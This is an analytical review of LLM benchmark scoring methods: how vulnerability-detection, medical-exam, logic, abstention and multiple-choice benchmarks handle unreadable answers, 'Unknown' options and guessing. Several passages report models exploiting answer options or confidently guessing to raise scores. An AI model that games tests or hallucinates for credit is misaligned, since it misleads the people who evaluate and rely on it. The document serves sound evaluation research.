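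In this example, accuracy falls by a tenth and conservative F1 falls by 60%. If half the functions were vulnerable, the same model would have an F1 of 25.3%, and conservative scoring with 10% of answers unreadable would lower it only to 21.3%.

Lu and Lagaisse do not report how many answers were unreadable, but their scores set a minimum. Both scoring rules count the same true positives. Each unreadable answer adds one false positive or one false negative under conservative scoring, and so adds one to the denominator of F1. The number of unreadable answers is therefore

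U = 2TP × (1/F1 conservative − 1/F1 valid-only).

With the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder correctly flagged at least one vulnerable function for 29 of the 200 vulnerabilities (14.5%), so it had at least 29 true positives. The formula then gives at least 1,200 unreadable answers, or 9% of the total. The test contains only 263 vulnerable functions, so most of the unreadable answers must be about safe functions, and the researchers must have counted those answers as false positives. For Qwen3 with the same prompt, the minimum is about 1,600 unreadable answers, or 12%.

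Few of the unreadable answers concerned vulnerable code, as the matched pairs show. Qwen2.5-Coder judged 1.52% of pairs correctly under conservative scoring and 1.66% under valid-only scoring, which correspond to 4 of 263 pairs and 4 of 241. Thus 22 pairs had at least one unreadable answer, and at most 22 vulnerable functions were affected. If the researchers had counted unreadable answers as "non-vulnerable", the model's F1 would have been about 8%, almost the same as its valid-only score. Qwen3's F1 would have been at least 5%, compared with its conservative score of 1.39%.

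Qwen2.5-Coder gave an unreadable answer in only one of the 263 pairs when asked the plain question, yet conservative scoring lowered its F1 from 5.51% to 3.72%. Almost all of this loss came from at least 300 unreadable answers about functions that the fixes had not touched.

Lu and Lagaisse say that reporting both scores separates the quality of the readable verdicts from the practical impact of failed replies. But conservative F1 exaggerates that impact. A tool that checks code needs a fallback for functions with unreadable replies. It can ignore them, which would give the invented model an F1 of 8.0%, or flag them for review, which would give 5.6%. To score the conservative 3.3%, it would have to ignore every vulnerable function in this group and flag every safe one, which no fixed fallback would do. Conservative F1 is useful as a lower limit, but not as an estimate of how a tool built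 on the model would perform.

### Readable answers and poor detection

A classifier that called every function in VentiVul vulnerable would have an F1 of 3.9%. Seven of the twelve conservative scores are below that baseline, including all six from the Qwen models. Under valid-only scoring, just three are clearly below it, so some of the results fall below the baseline because of the scoring rule.

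Lu and Lagaisse also tested two older kinds of detector, ReVeal and LineVul, which they had trained on existing collections of vulnerable code. One version of LineVul came close to answering "vulnerable" every time. It found all 263 vulnerable functions, but its accuracy of 3.38% implies that it called all but 187 of the 13,326 functions vulnerable. Its F1 of 3.93% is higher than every conservative score of the Qwen models.

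The highest F1 from DeepSeek or Mistral was 5.4%, with nearly every answer readable, so format failures do not explain their low scores. The matched pairs test more directly whether a model recognises a flaw, because the two versions of a function often differ by only a few lines. A pair counts as correct if the model calls the old version vulnerable and the fixed version non-vulnerable. No language model got more than 6% of the pairs right with any prompt, under either scoring rule.

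Mistral did best, getting 15 of 261 pairs right when its prompt included examples (excluding the two pairs used as examples). In the same run, it flagged at least one vulnerable function for 92 of the 200 vulnerabilities, but for at least 77 of those 92 it also flagged the fixed version. Its verdicts seem to have depended mostly on features the two versions share, such as the kind of operation the function performs.

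Even the 15 correct pairs are weak evidence that the model recognised the flaws. Pair accuracy doesn't show how often the model got both labels backwards, calling the fixed version vulnerable and the old one safe. If that happened about as often, the 15 correct pairs could be due to chance.

With the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder would have had low pair accuracy even if all its answers had been readable. Judging all 22 pairs with an unreadable answer correctly would have brought its total to only 26 of 263, or 9.9%. The result for Qwen3 is less certain. It had unreadable answers in 65 pairs, and judging them all correctly would have raised its pair accuracy from 1.9% to 26.6%. There is little reason to expect that, since it judged only 5 of the 198 pairs with readable answers correctly.

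Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that some functions labelled non-vulnerable may contain unreported flaws, so some answers counted as false alarms may be correct. The models also saw each function without the rest of the program, and they are small and dated by current standards. The results therefore do not reliably show what today's models can find, although the effect of the scoring rule does not depend on the model.

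The same study also applies valid-only scoring to ReVeal, one of its trained detectors. ReVeal turns code into a graph before classifying it, and this step failed on some functions, so the researchers scored ReVeal only on the rest. The reported percentages imply that it was scored on 131 of the 263 vulnerable functions. Its best F1, 8.65%, is the highest in the study, but the fair comparison is with the language models' valid-only scores, and even those cover many more functions.

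### What other benchmarks reward

Valid-only scoring can reward a model for leaving hard items unanswered. In the extreme case, a model that correctly flagged one vulnerable function in VentiVul and gave unreadable replies for the other 13,325 would have a valid-only F1 of 100% but a conservative F1 of 0.015%. Other benchmarks have different ways of discouraging this, but each creates another incentive.

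*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing examinations for health professions. It counts refusals, unreadable answers, technical failures and missing outputs as wrong, so every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult ones. Because the benchmark reports accuracy, each failure counts as one wrong answer, and prevalence does not magnify the penalty as it does in VentiVul.

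The rule rewards guessing, because a refusal scores nothing while a random choice among five options is right one time in five. In a further experiment, the researchers removed the images from 2,579 questions that depended on them to varying degrees. GPT-5 then refused 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, typically explaining that the figure was missing. When the researchers resent refused questions and allowed guessing, both models got about 25% right, only slightly better than chance. The refusals were therefore mostly reasonable, but they scored lower than guesses would have.

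Counting refusals as wrong can also make an effect look larger. Xun and colleagues measured how much images helped a model by subtracting its accuracy without them from its accuracy with them. They describe the first rule below as the most conservative, but it gives the largest effect because it lowers only the accuracy without images.

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
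| Count them as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Leave the refused questions out | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Fill them in with the accuracy of the forced guesses | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

GPT-5 mini appears to benefit from images slightly more than GPT-5 under the first rule, but less under the other two. The researchers consider those two a better guide to how the models use images, but they kept the first for their main results to treat all models alike.

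A benchmark can also use VentiVul's conservative rule without a large penalty. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) asked models whether sentences in 30 languages contained a grammatical error. It counted an empty reply as a false negative if the sentence had an error and as a false positive if it did not. An empty reply was therefore as bad as a wrong one, so a model could only gain by answering, even at random.

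Two features of M-GATE limit this rule's effect on the scores. Half the sentences in each language contain an error, so false positives on correct sentences can't dominate the score. And after a second model tried to interpret the responses that the first parser could not, fewer than 0.03% remained unreadable. At that rate, even VentiVul would have only about four extra errors. The rate varies between models, however, and Burkert and colleagues traced 47% of the unreadable responses to just one, Gemma 4 31B.

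The "NA" rule in the German survey study by von der Heyde and colleagues is more lenient because it counts an unclassified response as a miss for the correct category but not as a false positive for any other.

One of their results shows why it matters to count such responses. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o failed to classify 220 responses, 219 of which human coders had put in the category "no reason", which covers replies such as "don't know" and "???". The published counts give this category an F1 of 0.35. Leaving out the unclassified responses would have raised it to 0.48, even though the model had failed to classify about 60% of the category.

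Under this rule, a model scores higher by returning nothing than by returning a wrong label, because a wrong label counts as a false positive for another category as well as a miss. On VentiVul, the same rule would give the hypothetical model an F1 of 8.0% with 10% of its answers unreadable.

In 2023, Yoran and colleagues gave models half credit for returning no answer to a question with two possible answers. A coin flip earns the same on average, so blind guessing doesn't raise a model's expected score, but withholding any answer that is less than 50% likely to be right does. Half credit works for accuracy but has no direct equivalent in F1. Replacing the invented model's unreadable answers with coin flips would lower its F1 from 8.2% to about 6.3%, because half of the 1,306 affected safe functions would become false positives.

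*QuiLL* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025), another vulnerability benchmark, instead gives partial credit for the explanation. It tested models on 15 vulnerable pieces of code and their 15 fixed versions. GPT-4o mini reads each reply and records the verdict as "yes", "no" or "n/a". A correct verdict earns 0.6 points, and an explanation that resembles a reference explanation earns up to 0.4 more. An "n/a" never matches the correct label, so it loses the 0.6 points, but the rest of the reply can still earn credit. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 wrongly called a vulnerable function secure and still scored 0.15. A reply with no verdict would score the same if its explanation were equally close to the reference, so the formula rewards a model for writing about the right topic even when it does not answer the question.

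## Adding "Unknown" to true/false logic questions

The fact-checking studies could not show how many abstentions the "unclear" option itself had caused. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues tested this by giving models the same logic questions with and without an "Unknown" option. Every question had a definite answer, yet the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average. They concluded that models often abstain on questions they can answer. Their results show that the option causes abstentions, but much of the lost accuracy seems to have come from lucky guesses that models made when "Unknown" was not available.

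### The same questions in two formats

The questions came from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. FLD is a synthetic set in which a model must decide whether a list of artificial facts proves or disproves a conclusion, sometimes through a long chain of steps. FOLIO has premises in natural language and shorter chains. Both contain conclusions that the facts neither prove nor disprove, but the main test used only 250 true and 250 false conclusions from each.

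Ling and colleagues tested three small commercial models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. A partner company ran the models on its own hardware. The researchers warn that these versions perform very differently from the public ones, so the scores are a poor guide to the public models.

| Model and test | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Share answered "Unknown" | Accuracy of true/false answers when "Unknown" was allowed |
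|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 93.6% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. On average, the models answered "Unknown" on 34.5% of the items. Their wrong true/false answers fell from about 21% of all items to 6%, an improvement that the accuracy score doesn't measure.

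Adding "Unknown" as a fifth choice made little difference on four-option questions from science, medical, general-knowledge and reasoning tests. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of the items in any test.

### Letters, synonyms and "Cerulean"

The researchers relabelled the logic answers A, B and C to match the lettering of the four-option questions, which changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. Listing "Unknown" first or second instead of third changed it by at most 4.1 points. Neither the letters nor the position of "Unknown" explains why the logic questions produced so many more abstentions.

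Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with other words. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had about the same effect, and so did the irrelevant words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described its choice of "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers inferred that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, regardless of its wording.

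But the wording of the instruction also changed. With two options, it asked whether a conclusion was "true or false". Adding a third option changed the FLD instruction to "true, false, or undetermined", even when that option was "Cerulean". "Cerulean" was then the only listed option left for a model that judged a conclusion undetermined, so choosing it was a sensible reading of the prompt. To isolate the effect of an extra option, the researchers would have had to add "Cerulean" while still asking only whether the conclusion was true or false.

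The instruction for four-option questions did not change when "Unknown" was added, which may partly explain the contrast between the two kinds of question. Difficulty does not explain it, since GPT-5.4-nano got about half of the questions wrong in LogiQA, a four-option reasoning test, but chose "Unknown" on only 5.6% of them. On FOLIO, it got 16% wrong without the option and chose "Unknown" on 22% with it. Whatever the cause, a model's abstention rate is a poor way to compare its uncertainty across different kinds of question.

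### How many of the answers did the models know?

To test whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues continued each conversation that had ended in "Unknown" and asked for "True" or "False". The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Under the guessing correction introduced earlier, this is consistent with the models knowing about a third of the answers (2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32) and guessing the rest.

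The researchers call this share a strict lower bound, but a model with only a weak hunch on every item could also score 66%.

Besides removing an option, the follow-up message told the model to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out", which ruled out "undetermined" as the correct judgement. The model also had a second attempt, with its earlier reasoning still in context.

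The original scores give another estimate of how often the models had been right on the items they later called "Unknown". Adding that option lowered the models' accuracy by 19.8 points, and they abstained on 34.5% of the items. If they did equally well on the remaining items in both formats, they had originally been right on about 57% of the abstained items, which corresponds to knowing only 15% of them and guessing on the rest. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If accuracy on the remaining items was 86% without the option, rather than the 91% measured with it, the 57% would rise to 66%, matching the rerun.

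Together, the two estimates suggest that on roughly 5% to 11% of all items, the models chose "Unknown" when they could have answered correctly without guessing. This is a drawback of the option, but it affects far fewer items than the 34.5% abstention rate.

GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD show that the fall in accuracy can be misleading. Its drop from 61.9% to 23.2% is the largest in the study, and the researchers call it the clearest case against genuine uncertainty. But on the rerun it got only 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Correcting its original 61.9% for guessing also gives 23.8%, almost exactly its score with "Unknown" available. In the other five combinations of model and test, the corrected score is within 4 points of the score with the option. The models therefore scored about as they would have if they had answered only what they knew.

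The claim that the models "can" answer holds in a limited sense. As a group, they beat chance on the items they had called "Unknown" and probably knew some of the answers, but the rerun does not show that they could work out most of them.

### What the reasoning and the layers show

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models reach the right answer internally and then replace it with "Unknown" just before answering. To test this, they had a smaller language model read each written chain of reasoning and judge whether it supported the conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. The smaller model's judgment differed from the correct label for 34.4% of the chains without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. On the same items, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 79.4% without the option to 59.5% with it.

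The average change was small, but the reader's error rate rose from 49.7% to 59.4% on the items that matter, those where the models abstained. The reader found the correct conclusion in 40.6% of these chains and the opposite conclusion in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that this test can't establish on its own that the correct answer survived.

The reader was also biased towards definite answers, because it split long chains into overlapping passages and based its verdict on the passage with the strongest evidence for or against the conclusion. A chain that raised "true" as a possible answer but ended with "Unknown" because of a gap in the proof could therefore be counted as "true".

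One of the paper's examples shows how hard these chains are to interpret. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone", and the model had to judge whether he is an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forced Jack to be one and answered "Uncertain", FOLIO's version of "Unknown". Ling and colleagues treat this reasoning as having reached the correct answer, "false". But it shows only that the premises don't prove Jack is an iPhone, which would also be true if the answer were undetermined. The model didn't infer that Jack is not a phone because he is human. With only two options, it correctly answered "false", which it could do without that inference.

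A second example supports the researchers' broader claim better. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano worked through five linked facts and proved an FLD conclusion. With the option, it wrote that no single fact contained the required link and stopped. The model was clearly able to find the proof, but in this case the option cut its reasoning short rather than leading it to replace a finished answer at the last moment.

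The logit lens converts a model's internal state at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In tests on three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, adding an "Unknown" option raised the probability of "UNKNOWN" sharply in the last 8 of 33 layers. The rise was largest in the version trained on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), smaller in the version without further training, and very small in the version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

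However, listing a new word as an allowed answer in a prompt should raise that word's probability. To show that later layers overrode a correct answer, the researchers would also have needed to find "true" or "false" in the earlier layers. They did not measure this, and they describe it as a natural next step.

When the researchers repeated each abstained item three times, the models chose "Unknown" every time on 66.1% of the items, so the effect is not random noise, although real uncertainty about an item would also persist. Abstention was more common on FLD items with longer proofs, but it sometimes exceeded 20% even on those with one to three steps. In the Gemma family, instruction tuning increased abstention in the two smaller models but made little difference in the two larger ones, so the effect may be weaker in larger models generally.

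### When "Unknown" is the correct answer

The researchers also asked the models why they had abstained. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models gave insufficient facts as the reason, rather than the difficulty of the question. Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fail to recognise their own ability. But the original prompt had used the third option for conclusions that the facts left undetermined, so the explanation is consistent with the answer. "Unknown" is a claim about the facts in this test, and it is false for these items. Scoring it as an error is therefore fairer than doing the same with Global-Liar's "unclear", which described the model's own knowledge.

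On another 600 items that the facts left undetermined, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the items with definite answers, so they could often tell the two apart. Offering the option would raise accuracy if undetermined items made up more than about 19% of a test, because every answer to them is wrong in a two-label format. Ling and colleagues' main test contained none, so offering "Unknown" could only lower accuracy there unless it also improved the models' other answers.

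*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain from answering unanswerable questions. It used over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Some were mathematics and science problems with the background information deleted. The models replied freely, and a second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgements were 88% accurate on a human-annotated sample.

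Here, models usually failed by answering when they should have abstained. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it.

Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, but they report that precision was also generally high, meaning most abstentions were appropriate. In Ling and colleagues' tests, recall was 85.1%, but only about 60% of all "Unknown" answers were correct. The questions in the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but models may abstain unnecessarily more often when given an explicit third option than when they reply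 freely.

### The case against rewarding guesses

The strongest argument for allowing abstention is that scoring without credit for it encourages models to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, so this scoring favours models that confidently state falsehoods over models that admit uncertainty. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

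Their follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini therefore ranked higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

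When the prompt told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were correct. On a true/false test, even blind guesses would have been right half the time. Guessing therefore looks much less harmful when a model must choose between two labels than when it must supply a name or a date.

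Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. The break-even rule for Global-Liar's forced verdicts applies here too, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's probability of being right exceeds *t*. A penalty of 1 point therefore makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so any guess is worth making.

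Applying these penalties to Ling and colleagues' average results reverses their conclusion about which format is better. The scores below are in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Score without "Unknown" | Score with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 58.7 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 17.3 | 41.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −106.7 | 5.9 |

The two formats score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.35, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 57%. If the penalty is higher, the models were more useful with the "Unknown" option, despite the fall in accuracy. Ling and colleagues did not tell the models the penalty for an error, so the models had no stated threshold to follow.

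### What the two sides dispute

The studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Ling and colleagues say that they want to preserve abstention on undetermined items and that their findings are compatible with AbstentionBench. They do not dispute that accuracy scoring rewards guessing. The work of Kalai and colleagues does not require every abstention to be justified.

Ling and colleagues treat abstaining on an answerable question mainly as a habit that the prompt triggers. The opposing view is that it may be a reasonable response to low confidence, even if a forced guess would often have been right. The 66% rerun result doesn't settle the disagreement, because a model that is 66% confident should answer if the confidence threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 75%.

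Studies of models' written reasoning also disagree. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave definite answers, while Ling and colleagues report definite conclusions followed by "Unknown". Both could be right, since Kirichenko and colleagues used unanswerable questions and Ling and colleagues used answerable ones. But each study's method also favoured its own result. Ling and colleagues' reader looked for the most definite passage, while the judge in Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench became less precise when it also read the reasoning, especially for models trained to question themselves at length.

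A better test is whether models change how often they abstain when the penalty for an error changes. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But all four still answered too often at the 75% and 90% thresholds, where they would have scored higher by always abstaining. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept answering as penalties grew, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

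Models can also abstain too much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested GPT-4o on four-option questions, where a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. According to Moon's review of earlier work, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items in that study when instructed to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions to separate the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the threshold. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. This supports Ling and colleagues' view that the way a prompt offers abstention can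 matter more than the model's uncertainty.

Moon also found that the models had useful information about their own accuracy that their abstentions did not reflect. In one experiment, each model had to answer every question and then estimate whether its answer was correct. A program adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers and kept only the answers whose adjusted estimates were above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, it kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were correct. Under the "I abstain" instruction, the same models answered 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were correct. But the program's advantage depended on having suitable data for the adjustment. When Moon based the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another set about more obscure facts, the program did worse than the "I abstain" instruction at a 75% threshold.

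## Picking an option compared with computing the answer

A question with four numerical options is harder to guess than a true/false question, but the options also show a model that has attempted the problem which results are possible. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the same calculations with and without options. Accuracy was 30 to 45 percentage points higher with options. For the three models with the fullest data, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained after corrections for guessing, rounding and faulty answer keys.

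### The same 670 problems in two forms

The problems come from AtmosSci-Bench, a multiple-choice test in atmospheric science with 67 problem templates, each filled with ten sets of numbers. In option mode, a model received the problem with four options and returned a letter. In code mode, it received only the problem and had to write a Python function that computed the answer. The researchers ran the function and accepted results within 5% of the answer key, then regraded the same results with looser tolerances.

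The table applies the guessing correction for four options, (p − 1/4)/(3/4), and compares the result with the most lenient program score.

| Model | Options, raw | Options, corrected for guessing | Program, within 5% | Program, within 20% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
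| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

In the paper's headline range of 12 to 39 points, 12 is the smallest gap without faulty keys and 39 is the largest gap in this table, rounded up. The format also affects the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-flash beats GPT-5.5 by 8 points when the models choose an option, but loses by 6 or 7 when they have to compute the answer.

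### Other explanations for the gap

Quadrupling the tolerance raised the program scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points, so strict grading caused few of the failures.

Faulty answer keys explain more. Ran and colleagues had two models check whether each problem was well posed and two models solve it without seeing the key. GPT-5.4 was one of the models in each pair. They rejected a template only if both checkers flagged it and the solvers either agreed on an answer that contradicted the key or disagreed with each other. After a further check for differences in units, 19 of the 67 templates failed the audit, which left 480 problems. The researchers could repeat the comparison on these problems only for the three models they had run in option mode themselves, because they had taken the other option scores from the AtmosSci-Bench paper.

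| Model | Gap, all 670 problems | Gap, 480 sound problems | Chose the keyed option, 190 faulty problems | Program matched the key, 190 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 30.8 | 15.5 | 89% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.5 | 12.1 | 66% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 38.3 | 26.7 | 83% | 10% |

The last two columns are derived from the published scores. On problems with a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, the models still usually chose the option marked correct, but their programs rarely produced that option's value. A faulty key therefore lowers a program's score far more than an option score, and someone who looked only at the option scores would have little reason to suspect the keys.

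Guessing cannot account for the remaining difference. On the sound problems, Gemini's programs failed 97 times and its option answers only 17 times, so it chose the right option on at least 80 of the 97 problems that its programs got wrong. Blind guessing would have got about 24 of them right. GPT-5.5 chose the right option on at least 54% of the problems that its programs got wrong, and DeepSeek-V4-flash on at least 75%. The models may have been able to compute some of these answers correctly on another attempt, but correcting for guessing removes only a small part of what the options contribute.

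Writing a working program is itself a skill, so difficulty with programming could also lower scores. To check this, Ran and colleagues compared programs with answers worked out in prose on a separate set of 436 problems, with no options in either format. GPT-5.5 scored 90.8% with programs and 88.1% in prose, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 81.7% with programs and 83.1% in prose. Programming is therefore unlikely to explain these two models' gaps. They did not test Gemini in prose. Having to write a program can lower weaker models' scores, so the researchers treat the gaps at the bottom of their table as upper bounds on the effect of the format.

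Scoring is also stricter in code mode. If a problem asks for several quantities, the program must get all of them right, while in option mode the model only has to choose one letter. Part of the gap may come from this stricter scoring rather than from any shortcut.

DeepSeek-V4-flash with reasoning switched on often reached its output limit before returning a letter, so Ran and colleagues excluded that version from both modes. Counting the missing letters as errors would have lowered its option score and could have hidden the gap.

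### How a wrong solution leads to the right option

When a model's program produced a value that was far off, its written answer in option mode often contained the same value, followed by the letter of the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model also wrote that its value was not on the list. The options thus exposed an error that the model would not have detected in an ordinary calculation.

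Models probably don't gain from options mainly by working out an answer and picking the closest option. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. On questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them, the models had picked the option closest to their free answer in only about 23% of cases.

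In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) checked whether five models from 2024 reasoned correctly when they chose correct answers. They used 300 school mathematics problems and 300 puzzles about where people and objects are, and asked each as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true/false question. Trained students marked the reasoning as correct only if every step was right. The multiple-choice questions ended with the option "Something else", which was sometimes the correct answer.

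| Model and question | Correct selection | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, puzzles, "Something else" is correct | 83.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, puzzles, "False" is correct | 97.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics, "False" is correct | 96.7% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 7B, mathematics, "True" is correct | 98.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics, "Something else" is correct | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics, five options | 11.7% | 47.0% |

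At least half of GPT-4o's correct selections in the first row came with faulty reasoning. When the right answer is missing from the list, a model may reach a wrong result that is also missing, and so correctly choose "Something else" for the wrong reason. Similarly, when a question proposes a false answer, almost any wrong result also leads to the correct choice, "False". Gemma scored high because it answered "True" to nearly everything.

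In the last two rows, the models lost marks on problems they had solved. GPT-3.5 often calculated the right number, failed to find it among the options and chose the closest one instead of "Something else". Choosing the closest option can gain a mark despite a wrong calculation if the right answer is listed, but it loses the mark for a correct calculation if the answer is missing. This helps explain why options did not inflate scores overall in this study. On the mathematics problems, models scored significantly higher in the open format than in multiple choice in 8 of 15 comparisons, and significantly lower in 2.

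### Choosing without seeing the question

The options alone can also give away the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the options, in eight random orders per question. It was right 38.3% of the time, and it was right in all eight trials on 1,419 questions, where chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one.

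Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times and gave the remaining 8,128 to other models, again without the question text. The correct answer was A in 29% of these questions, so a model that picks A more often than the other letters can score above 25% without using the content of the options. To correct for this, Ovcharov multiplied the share of a model's answers that went to each letter by the share of questions for which that letter was correct, added the products, and subtracted the sum from the model's score.

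| Model | Score without the question | Expected from letter habit | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used as the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

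Llama 3.1 8B's score would have been misleading evidence that it could answer questions from the options alone, because it chose A on 92% of the questions, which accounts for nearly all of its score. Removing the questions that one model could guess did not stop stronger models from guessing answers on the test. On a sample of the removed questions, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9%, which implies that it could answer about 60% of the whole exam from the options alone.

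A second test separates a model's preference for a position from its use of the options' content, without an estimate. Ovcharov placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, however strongly it prefers one position. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% when the correct option was first to 65% when it was last, but its four accuracies added up to 143%. GPT-5.6's added up to 201%.

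These results don't show that the models ignore the question when they can see it. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of the remaining items when given the question. Choosing correctly without the question can also require legal knowledge. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "minor everyday transactions", which is the civil code's wording, and "various everyday transactions". Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the law, though not the ability to apply it to a question. Ovcharov also looked for signs that the models had memorised the published examination and found none that explained the excess.

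Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, defend some of the success models have when they see only the answer options. They read 180 chains of reasoning that three models had written while answering school science questions this way. The models recalled facts, eliminated false statements and tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and chose correctly, its reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Relying on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, was associated with wrong answers.

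Some items were still faulty. One asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine", explaining that the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the right answer. Balepur and colleagues treat written reasoning only as soft evidence because it may not reveal how a model chose.

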